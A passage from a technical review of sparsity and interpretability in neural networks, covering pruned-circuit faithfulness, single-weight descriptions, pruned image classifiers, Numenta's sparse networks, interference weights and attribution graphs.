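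The original finding mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing "he" or "she" after a name, and for a harder pronoun task with two names. For choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuit size by the number of nodes, so these results don't depend on the advantage sparse models get when edges are counted.

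Drori then changed the first task into nonsense. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word became "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed only about 10 nodes, but anyone who didn't know the task was meaningless would still find a 30-node circuit small and convincing.

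Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. In the punctuation task, one node in the pruned model was active on questions and almost inactive otherwise. In the complete model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether it was a question. In the pronoun task, an attention head in the complete model attended mostly to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the head spread its attention evenly, and it worked only because the remaining values were strong at names and weak at other words.

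The task with two names gave the clearest evidence that a pruned circuit can explain the model wrongly. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The pruning examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender, because they followed the second rule.

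Rescaling explains part of the problem. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in a direction that favours "she", in a residual stream of size 10. The final normalisation divides their total of 5 by 10, giving a signal of 0.5. If pruning keeps only 5 of the nodes and the stream shrinks to size 1, the signal is still 0.5, so a tenth of the nodes seem to produce the whole signal. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They also handled names of the same gender better in one model but worse in another, so this is not a full solution.

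Drori's results can't be applied directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits. Averages might have been more faithful, as Drori says, but would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because it correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. Most of the circuits behind the 16-fold average haven't been tested in this way, so the figure measures how small a working circuit can be, which may be smaller than the mechanism the model uses.

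Drori says the results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed" and leave open whether training with sparse weights is a good approach. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. A commenter on the post proposes letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to ablate. A circuit that works only because the deleted nodes' effects happen to cancel would then fail.

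### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also test weight-sparse training without circuits, by checking whether a single weight has an understandable purpose. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) does this for OpenAI's code model, one of Drori's sparse models, and two dense models (Drori's and Pythia-70M).

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model looked at those places and wrote short Python tests, such as whether the current token is "import" or "from", that might identify when the weight matters. To score a test, the researchers restored the weight only where the test was true and calculated

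recovery = (L_without − L_test)/(L_without − L_full)

where L_full is the loss of the complete model, L_without is the loss without the weight, and L_test is the loss with the weight partly restored. If the three losses are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, recovery is 75%. A weight counted as interpretable if its best test recovered at least 75% of the effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The test also had to be true at no more than half of all positions, and it had to work on text that the language model had not seen.

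According to the study's conference abstract, 17–35% of nonzero weights in the sparse models meet this standard, compared with 5–9% in the dense ones. Another version of the study gives 12–31% for the sparse models. That version also reports rescoring the descriptions on ten separate text samples, and almost none of the dense models' descriptions proved reliable.

This evidence avoids Drori's main objection because it leaves the rest of the model intact and doesn't involve searching for a convenient set of nodes. It also gives more detail than a description of a neuron. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits, a distinction the label "detects digits" would omit. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, a test that used only the current token failed completely, but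 one that used context from up to eight tokens back worked well, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before.

The descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation. Most are simple checks of one token. The percentage of weights with a passing description varies by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the sparse models scored higher each time. So far, at least 65% of the nonzero weights in these small models have no description that passes. Some of these weights may have a clear purpose that the method cannot describe, because Python tests of nearby tokens can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

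## Image models pruned after training

Weight-sparse transformers take a lot of compute to train. Pruning takes far less because it starts from a finished dense model and deletes most of its weights. However, tests on image classifiers suggest that pruning does not make models easier to interpret. If it did, researchers could get sparse, readable connections from almost any network with little extra compute.

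### Two rules for deleting weights

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) pruned the image classifier AlexNet this way and retrained the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. They removed 89% of the network's 61 million weights without losing accuracy.

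The pruned AlexNet had sparse weights but not sparse activations. Han and colleagues reported that 11% of its weights were nonzero, compared with 54% of its activations. In VGG-16, a larger classifier, the figures were 7.5% and 64%.

Magnitude pruning ignores the size of the numbers that a weight multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule called Wanda that takes this into account. Its first step gives each weight a score,

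score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ measures the overall size of input j on some sample data. Its second step deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix, so every unit loses the same share of its inputs.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and the corresponding inputs are usually around 100 and 1. The first weight contributes about 10 to the sum and the second about 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, while Wanda would delete the second. Large language models have a few channels with values about 100 times larger than usual, so the choice of method matters. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60% to 47% with magnitude pruning, but only to 54% with Wanda.

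Although Wanda uses activations to choose which weights to delete, it produces only weight sparsity.

### Single units before and after pruning

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether pruning makes individual units easier to interpret. Pruning might help by removing clutter, or hurt by forcing the network to represent several concepts in each unit. They repeatedly pruned 20% of the remaining weights in ResNet-50, another image classifier. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network so it could learn new representations.

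To match units to concepts, they used a method from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It relies on a collection of images in which people have labelled the pixels that belong to objects, textures, colours and so on. The method marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then compares them with the pixels labelled for each concept:

score = pixels in both sets / pixels in either set

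If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, "dog" covers 800, and 120 are in both sets, the score is 120/1,680, or 0.07. Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if it scored more than 0.05 on some concept. This standard is lenient, since the unit in this example passes even though 880 of the 1,000 pixels it marked are not part of a dog.

Among the 2,048 units examined, the number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they matched stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. Below that, both declined gradually, as did the network's accuracy. With 11% of the weights remaining, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those, or a little over half of the original group, matched the same concept as before.

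von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, reached a similar result with GoogLeNet, using an automatic score for how alike the images that activate a unit look. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was only 0.09. But the score was also high for pruned networks that guessed almost at random, so, like the description scores of SAE latents from random transformers, it says little about what a network has learned.

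Both studies tested when a unit fires, but sparse weights should mainly help explain how its activation is computed. Pruning could make that computation much easier to trace without changing the concept the unit represents. Researchers have to compare circuits to find out whether it does.

### A control that separates pruning from finetuning

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) made this comparison using DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Wanda removed 70% or 90% of its weights. Each pruned model was then briefly trained further, or finetuned, to recover accuracy, with the deleted weights fixed at zero. Some learned from the correct labels, and others learned to imitate the original model's predictions.

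Finetuning changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned a dense copy on the labels. The original model classified 83.7% of images correctly, and the finetuned dense copy classified 81.6% correctly. The pruned models finetuned on the labels classified 80.4% correctly at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

One of the study's measures was how well important neurons in the last block distinguish a class from all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.85 in the original model, 0.77 in the dense copy, and 0.79 in the model pruned to 70%. Finetuning therefore caused the drop, and pruning slightly reversed it. Without the dense copy, the drop would have looked like an effect of pruning. In DeiT-B, an older model, pruning made this measure worse. The study also measured how well SAE features distinguish classes, and pruning did not improve this.

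A common test of maps that show which pixels are behind a prediction can also mislead. The test deletes pixels in the map's order of importance, and a rapid fall in the model's confidence is taken as evidence of a good map. Pruned models did lose confidence faster, but they also did so when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. At 90% sparsity, the map's advantage over a random order had almost disappeared, so the faster fall came from the pruned models' fragility and not from better maps.

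### More modular weights

The weights themselves did become more modular. Zhang measured this with a method from *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), treating each MLP block as a graph in which a weight's absolute value is the strength of a link. An algorithm divides the units into 12 groups, trying to keep strong links inside them. It then calculates what share of each group's link strength leads outside the group and adds up the 12 shares to give the "cut". The modularity gap is

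gap = average cut after shuffling the weights − cut of the real weights

The shuffled copies contain the same weights, including the zeros, in random positions. They are needed because any sparse graph is easier to divide than a dense one. The gap was 0.27 in both dense models, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%.

These increases are large in relative terms, but the groups are still far from separate. Since the cut is a sum over 12 groups, a gap of 1.03 means the average group keeps about 9 percentage points more of its link strength inside than it would in a shuffled network. Most of the added structure lies in the positions of the zeros. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among their existing positions, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

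### Class circuits of almost the same size

A more modular network might make each decision with a smaller, more separate circuit. Zhang tested this by looking for class circuits, which are small sets of nodes that can reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to a class, such as "American alligator". The model has 74,160 nodes, including its MLP neurons, its attention heads' queries, keys and values, and the channels that each block reads and writes. As in the weight-sparse transformers, a trained mask keeps some nodes and replaces the others with their averages.

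Jacob Drori had shown that this kind of search can find circuits the model does not use, and Zhang found the same problem here. Zhang trained a mask on labels that assigned the images of one class to an unrelated class, and the resulting circuits did so with 93% accuracy, using 19% of the dense model's nodes. Zhang therefore trained the masks to match the model's own decisions, right or wrong. To stop a few nodes from compensating for the loss of many others, Zhang also kept LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining signal after ablation by preventing its divisor from falling below its value in the complete model.

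A circuit can also look small because it imitates its model badly, so the comparison has to hold fidelity equal. The study measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a model predicts "alligator" for 10 of 100 images. A useless circuit that never predicts it would agree with the model 90% of the time, but its κ would be 0. For each class, Zhang used the lowest κ that any model's circuit had reached as the target and trimmed the other models' circuits until they just met it. The average target was 0.69.

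Across 100 classes, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,000. The four models pruned with Wanda had circuits 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 more nodes. Finetuning explains only part of the increase. In a separate comparison, the finetuned dense copy had circuits 0.24 points larger than the original's, and the circuits of the label-trained model at 70% sparsity were a further 0.58 points larger. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points.

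The circuits did not become more separate either. In the dense model, 2.66% of nodes appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits. This shared core was slightly larger in every pruned model, and at 90% sparsity it was also larger relative to the size of the circuits.

The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. No setting produced a clear decrease, but pruned models may need larger circuits simply because replacing nodes with their average activations damages them more. Replacing a random 10% of nodes this way left the dense model with 76% of its accuracy, the models at 70% sparsity with about half of theirs, and those at 90% with almost none. When Zhang instead replaced nodes with their activations on other images, one model at 70% sparsity still had larger circuits, but its counterpart at 90% showed no clear difference. Without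 the limit on LayerNorm, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller, though the difference was within the margin of error.

### Counting nodes and counting weights

Counted in weights, the same circuits look very different. Zhang counted nearly every nonzero weight that feeds a node in the circuit, and by this measure the circuits were about 3 times smaller at 70% sparsity and 9 times smaller at 90%. The figures for the label-trained models show why:

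| | Dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Weights that survive pruning | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Circuit's share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit's weights as a share of the dense model's weights | 22.8% | 7.3% | 2.5% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. It falls by factors of 3.1 and 9.2 because pruning deleted weights throughout the network, not because the circuit uses a smaller part of it. Keeping the same nodes and deleting 90% of their weights at random would reduce the count by a factor of 10, even if the resulting model no longer worked.

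Having fewer weights still helps somewhat, because each neuron has fewer inputs to explain. But the number of neurons stays about the same, and a circuit of 11,000 nodes is far too large to read with or without pruning. A drop in the number of weights is therefore poor evidence that a model makes decisions in a simpler way. Researchers who report circuit size should give the number of neurons and the number of weights, along with the share of surviving weights that the circuit uses.

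### Putting the deleted weights back

The comparison would mean little if the circuits were artefacts of the search, so Zhang checked them without relying on ablation. Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% in one step and skipped the finetuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights between nodes in the circuit found in the dense model, and measured how much of the lost log-probability of the correct class came back. For comparison, Zhang restored the same number of weights from the circuits of three other classes or from random sets of nodes.

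Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights from the alligator circuit. Across all 100 classes, restoring weights from a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring weights from other circuits or random sets undid at most 42%. The restored weights were about 5% of those Wanda deleted.

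To test whether the circuits simply contained weights that matter for every class, Zhang restored weights from outside the circuit that were in the same layers and had similar pruning scores. When their numbers matched the circuit's exactly in each layer and range of scores, restoring them undid 8% of the damage from Wanda, compared with 94% for the circuit. Restoring weights chosen by their estimated importance for the class, without using a circuit, undid at most 65%.

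This is strong evidence that the dense model's circuits contain connections that their classes depend on, but it doesn't show that each circuit is the only possible one. Even when two searches used the images in the same order, they produced circuits of similar size in which only about 65% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Zhang ran the restoration test only on circuits from dense models, so there is less evidence for the pruned models' circuits.

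### Why weight-sparse training gave a different result

Gao and colleagues found circuits with one sixteenth as many edges in their weight-sparse transformers. The choice of measure may be one reason, since their masks select nodes but their main result is a count of edges. When Zhang counted the same circuits both ways, there was a slight increase in nodes but a ninefold decrease in edges. The measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference, however. Drori's weight-sparse models usually had circuits with fewer nodes, though some of those circuits were unfaithful.

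The pruned models are also much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, where about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and a typical neuron has only a handful of input weights. A neuron in DeiT-III's MLP blocks has inputs from 768 channels, so it keeps about 230 input weights at 70% sparsity and 77 at 90%. Zhang only partly tested this explanation. Going from 70% to 90% did not make the circuits smaller, but they might shrink at much higher sparsity. Pruning alone is unlikely to reach that level and leave a useful model, since accuracy had already fallen by about 20 points at 90%.

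Zhang's preferred explanation is that the sparsity was imposed after training rather than during it. Weight-sparse training lets a model organise its computation around a small number of connections, and removed connections can return later in training. Pruning deletes connections from a model that learned without this constraint, and neither Wanda nor magnitude pruning preferentially keeps weights that serve a single class. Training DeiT-III with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation, but Zhang did not do so. The indirect evidence is mixed. Zhang cites image networks trained to have modular weights, which developed smaller class circuits, but also a method that rewrites the weights of a finished language model as sparse factors and finds smaller circuits. Sparsity imposed after training may therefore still help if it comes with new units.

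The tasks also differ. Choosing between two ways to close a string in Python may need a much smaller circuit than recognising an alligator among 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. No experiment has yet compared the two training methods on the same task, so the effect of the task is unclear.

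## Networks that are sparse in both ways

The Sparse Transformer has few active neurons but dense weights, and the pruned image models have the reverse. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) combined both kinds of sparsity in small networks. They worked at Numenta, a company that models its algorithms on the neocortex, and wanted networks that tolerate noise and need less computation. They did not aim for interpretability or examine what any unit represents, but they did calculate how often a unit fires by accident, which depends on both kinds of sparsity.

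### How often a unit fires by accident

Suppose a unit reads *s* of *n* inputs, each with a weight of 1, and ignores the rest. Each input is on or off, and the unit fires if at least *t* of the inputs it reads are on. Exactly *a* of the *n* inputs, chosen at random, are on.

Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(s, b) ways to pick b inputs that the unit reads, and C(n − s, a − b) ways to pick the other a − b from the inputs it ignores. Multiplying the two gives the number of patterns with an overlap of exactly b. Dividing by the number of all possible patterns, and adding up every overlap that reaches the threshold, gives

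P(false match) = Σ C(s, b) × C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a), for b from t to min(s, a)

Suppose the unit reads 20 of 1,000 inputs and has a threshold of 10, so it still fires when half of its pattern is missing. If 20 random inputs are on, the average overlap is 0.4, and the chance of reaching 10 is about 1 in 8 trillion. If 500 random inputs are on, the average overlap is 10, and the unit fires by accident more often than not.

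| Inputs | Active inputs | Nonzero weights | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The second and third rows are equal because swapping a and s does not change the formula. At this threshold, neither sparse weights nor sparse activations are enough alone. Raising the threshold to 20 would cut the chance in the second row to about 1 in a million, but the unit would then miss its pattern whenever a single input dropped out. The last row shows that the number of inputs also matters, since 20 active inputs overlap by accident far more often among 200 than among 1,000.

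The formula assumes that all patterns are equally likely, which is not true of real inputs. Ahmad and Scheinkman note that if a network mostly receives ten patterns, the error rate can be around 10%. In their simulations with graded activations and weights, false matches still became rarer as the number of inputs grew, but much larger activations made them more common, because a few strong inputs can push a unit over its threshold.

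A unit with a low chance of false matches can still have more than one meaning. If 10 of the unit's 20 inputs signal poetry and the other 10 signal dice, it fires on either subject, and its chance of firing on a random pattern is still 1 in 8 trillion.

### Numenta's networks and the noise test

Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks combine sparse weights with k-winners, another name for TopK applied to activations. The weights that can be nonzero in a layer are chosen at random before training, and the other connections stay missing permanently. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, one connection can replace another during training.

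With k-winners, a few units can come to win on most inputs while the others stay silent. To prevent this, the program multiplies each unit's score by a boost before it picks the winners:

boost = e^(β × (target share − recent share))

The recent share is how often a unit has recently been among the winners. With β = 1.5 and a target of 14%, the boost multiplies the score of a unit that has not won recently by 1.23, and the score of a unit that has won half the time by 0.58. The boost affects only which units win, and the winners output their unboosted values.

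The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ahmad and Scheinkman tested the networks at 11 noise levels, turning between 0% and 50% of each image's pixels nearly white. Across all levels, the best sparse network gave 103,764 correct answers out of a possible 110,000, and the best dense one gave 97,040, although the dense network was slightly more accurate on clean images (99.3% against 99.1%).

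They also tried four versions of the hidden layer, the last layer before the output. All four networks had capped activations and dense weights in their earlier layers, which scan the image with small filters.

| Weights in the hidden layer | At most 14% of its units active | No cap on its activations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% nonzero | 103,764 | 70,566 |
| All nonzero | 100,322 | 102,328 |

The cap made a large difference when the weights were sparse and very little when they were dense. The network with sparse weights and no cap scored worse than any other in the test, including the fully dense ones, so Ahmad and Scheinkman's conclusion that there is a benefit to sparsity "at any level" is too strong. The false-match formula doesn't explain the bad score, because the hidden layer's inputs were equally sparse in all four networks. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the capped layers had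 700 units and the uncapped ones had 1,000.

In a similar network for spoken words, 12.5% of the hidden layer's inputs were active and 40% of its weights were nonzero, so the layer needed one twentieth as many multiplications as a dense one. But the network ran no faster than a dense network, because the software could not skip the zeros. Hunter and colleagues, including Ahmad, took up that problem two years later.

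### Sparser weights, more peaked activations

Gao and colleagues have the best evidence on how weight sparsity and activation sparsity interact in a language model. Their weight-sparse transformers also limit activations mildly, keeping only the quarter with the largest absolute values wherever a block reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back.

The cap does not apply to the residual stream itself. A model with eight layers has 16 blocks. If each one wrote to a random quarter of the channels, only 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, would remain untouched. The L0 of these activations is therefore close to its maximum even if most of them are tiny, so the team measured kurtosis instead:

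kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ / (average of (x − m)²)²

where m is the average of x. Fourth powers give extreme values much more weight, so kurtosis is high when most numbers lie close to the average and a few lie far away. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 1 number in 100 is 1 or −1, equally often, and the rest are zero, the kurtosis is 100. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 and −0.01 makes every number nonzero but lowers the kurtosis only to 98.

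The team compared models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion weights in total. The kurtosis of the final residual activations rose when fewer weights were nonzero, and also when the model was larger but had the same number of nonzero weights. If the logarithmic scale on their chart uses natural logarithms, the average kurtosis ranged from roughly 10 to 70.

Sparse weights probably lead to sparse activations because spreading a concept over many channels uses up weights. If a concept occupies 100 channels, a neuron needs 100 weights to write it, and each neuron that reads it in full needs another 100. If the concept occupies one channel, each of these neurons needs only one weight for it. Gao and colleagues argue that sparse weights therefore discourage a model from spreading concepts out. If each concept has its own channel and few concepts are present at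 once, most channels will be near zero. This explanation fits the result but is a conjecture, since the team did not measure how many channels each concept occupied.

High kurtosis can also have less interesting causes. A wide model with few weights may leave many channels almost unused. If kurtosis is calculated across the channels at one position in the text, a few channels that are large on every input would raise it without carrying any information. Ordinary language models are known to have such channels. Ruling out these explanations would require checking how often each channel is active and on which inputs.

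### Why a strict cap on activations backfires

Gao and colleagues also varied the cap while keeping the number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights fixed. A moderate cap improved the trade-off between how well a model predicts text and how small its circuits are. A much stricter cap made the trade-off worse again, so that other settings gave both better predictions and smaller circuits.

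They don't explain either effect. A moderate cap may help by removing small activations that are mostly interference, so that a circuit needs fewer nodes to compensate for them. Both this explanation and the following one, of why a strict cap hurts, are guesses.

Consider a neuron that reads five channels, and suppose that channels are active independently of one another.

| Share of channels active | Chance that none of the five is active | Chance that two or more are active |
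|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 24% | 37% |
| 1 in 64 | 92% | 0.2% |

With the stricter cap, the neuron nearly always receives nothing and almost never has two pieces of information to combine. The same rarity that protects Numenta's units from false matches is a drawback here. Training can reduce the problem by connecting neurons to channels that tend to be active together, but a neuron that is silent on most inputs provides less training signal. Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons in their models even with the milder cap.

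The Sparse Transformer can work with only 8 of its 8,192 neurons active partly because each neuron takes input from all 256 residual channels, and any number of those channels can be active. A limit on active neurons that works well with dense weights may therefore be far too strict with sparse weights.

### Whether sparse weights can replace sparse activations

Gao and colleagues also conclude from the same experiment that sparse weights allow more activations to be nonzero "without collapsing into polysemantic features". If so, sparse weights serve part of the purpose of the strict cap on nonzero activations in an SAE or the Sparse Transformer.

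The earlier SAE example shows how this could happen. Its decoder columns, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), rebuilt the features A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) by mixing, which a cap of one active latent prevented. Limiting the weights also prevents mixing. If only two of the four decoder weights can be nonzero, the columns can rebuild both features only if one points along A and the other along B. Each latent then has one meaning, even though both can be active at once.

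The example depends on A and B lining up with the channels. If they were diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the same two-weight decoder would need both latents for each feature. A transformer trained with sparse weights can learn to align its features with the channels, and the kurtosis result suggests that it does so to some extent. An SAE trained on a finished dense model can't change the directions of that model's features.

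The direct evidence for the claim is thin. The experiment measured circuit size and prediction loss, not whether people could describe what the units respond to. Smaller circuits may well mean that units have clearer meanings, but the two did not change together in the pruned image models. Even the weight-sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes. Gao and colleagues suggest that widening the models from thousands of units to the millions found in large SAEs might fix this, or that a little superposition is useful to a model.

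They speculate, but have not tested, that a mixture-of-experts design like that of Qwen3-30B-A3B would help in the same way. Each token in such a model passes through only a few of a layer's MLP blocks, so the model might be able to have more nonzero weights before its computations start to overlap.

### The experiment nobody has run

To find out how the two sparsities combine, researchers would have to vary them independently in one kind of model and measure both the meaning of the units and the size of the circuits. Each existing study does only part of this:

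| Study | Cap on activations | Sparsity of weights | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Scheinkman | on or off in one layer | 30% or 100% nonzero | accuracy with noise |
| Gao and colleagues | varied | varied | circuit size |
| Korznikov and colleagues | varied | always dense | meaning of neurons, circuit size |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | not varied separately | sparse or dense | meaning of single weights |

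The last row covers the study of single weights in OpenAI's and Jacob Drori's models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found reliable descriptions for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. Drori followed OpenAI's training procedure closely in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, so the sparse model probably had a cap on its activations as well. The dense model had no sparsity constraint, so some of the difference may come from the activation cap.

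Some of the models needed for a fair comparison already exist. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models with dense weights, along with copies saved at every tenth of training. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also hosts a two-layer model called *no_topk*, with 1% of its weights nonzero and no cap on activations. It was released without a comparison to a capped version, and it differs from the 35 models in depth, width and training data, so researchers would still have to train a matching set. They would also have to adjust the widths so that all the models predict text about equally well. Otherwise, a badly trained model could be mistaken for a simple one.

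Korznikov and colleagues found that neurons in models with dense weights had much lower description scores without the activation cap. If sparse weights can replace sparse activations, removing the cap from a model with sparse weights should lower the scores much less. If the scores drop just as much, a model will need both kinds of sparsity to have readable units and short lists of connections, and the strict cap that makes its units readable may also make its circuits worse.

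## Few connections between sparse features

An SAE limits how many features are active at once, but not how many other features each one affects, so the connections between features can be as dense as the model's weights.

### Virtual weights and interference

Suppose a researcher has trained two dictionaries (sets of learned latents) on an earlier and a later layer of a model. Latent j in the first dictionary writes along its decoder column dⱼ, and latent i in the second reads along its encoder row eᵢ. The virtual weight between them is

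Vᵢⱼ = eᵢ · dⱼ

This is zero only when the two directions are exactly perpendicular.

Consider a model with two channels and three tasks. French text should make it favour French words, Python code should make it favour brackets, and sports news should make it favour team names. The ideal table of weights has three ones and six zeros. But three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so the model spaces them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If each later latent reads along the direction of the feature it needs, the virtual weights are:

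| Later latent | From "French text" | From "Python code" | From "sports news" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours French words | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Favours brackets | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Favours team names | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six values of −0.5 are interference weights, which connect unrelated features only because the features' directions overlap. No other choice of directions gives the ideal table, because that table has rank 3 and any product that passes through two channels has rank at most 2.

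Interference can be harmless. If French text and Python code never occur together, French text only lowers the input of a bracket latent that would be inactive anyway. But when Python code contains a French comment, both latents receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct amount. The virtual weight is −0.5 in both cases, so a reader has to know which features occur together to tell whether the interference matters.

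In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a small network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a network with a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

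The same problem occurs in a language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. They described its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh this connection, but whenever it changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

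Large virtual weights are sometimes useful. For example, the largest ones for a latent that fires on Chinese text favour parts of Chinese characters. Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by an estimate of how much deleting each one would change the model's predictions. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07.

That still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. A better ranking probably wouldn't help much, because nearly half of the weights in a random sample improved the predictions at least slightly. However, an estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit. Turner and colleagues suspect that a much sparser description would require a different set of features.

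### Tracing one prompt at a time

On any one prompt, most latents and most of the connections between them are inactive. Attribution graphs take advantage of this by describing only the latents active on a particular prompt. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, and add the transcoder's errors back in as separate nodes. The connections between latents are then linear, and the edge from latent s to latent t has strength

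Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the virtual weight, including paths through the fixed attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to the total input it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, had already used transcoders to split circuits into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't.

In the three-task example, a French prompt gives a graph with a single edge of strength 1. The features for code and sports and the latents for brackets and team names are inactive, so all the interference disappears.

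Real graphs are larger. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". The three main paths in the graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through latents that favour the word's first letter and then through latents that favour "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers delete those with little influence on the answer. Their default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

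However, a graph that explains the answer to one prompt may not apply to another. Even for that one prompt, it omits some causes of the answer. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why an attention head attended to it. The graph also leaves out inactive latents. Familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" latents, so an explanation of why it answers a question may depend on latents that don't fire on that prompt.

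The transcoder may also compute an answer differently from the model. In one puzzle, the model has to match Copenhagen to its country, as Zagreb is matched to Croatia. Transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a chain of seven steps, all through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder compresses this chain into latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model builds up the answer over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues check their explanations by changing latents in the real model. The effects match the graph fairly well one layer later, but the differences grow over later layers.

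To recover some generality, they adjust each virtual weight by how strongly the two latents fire together:

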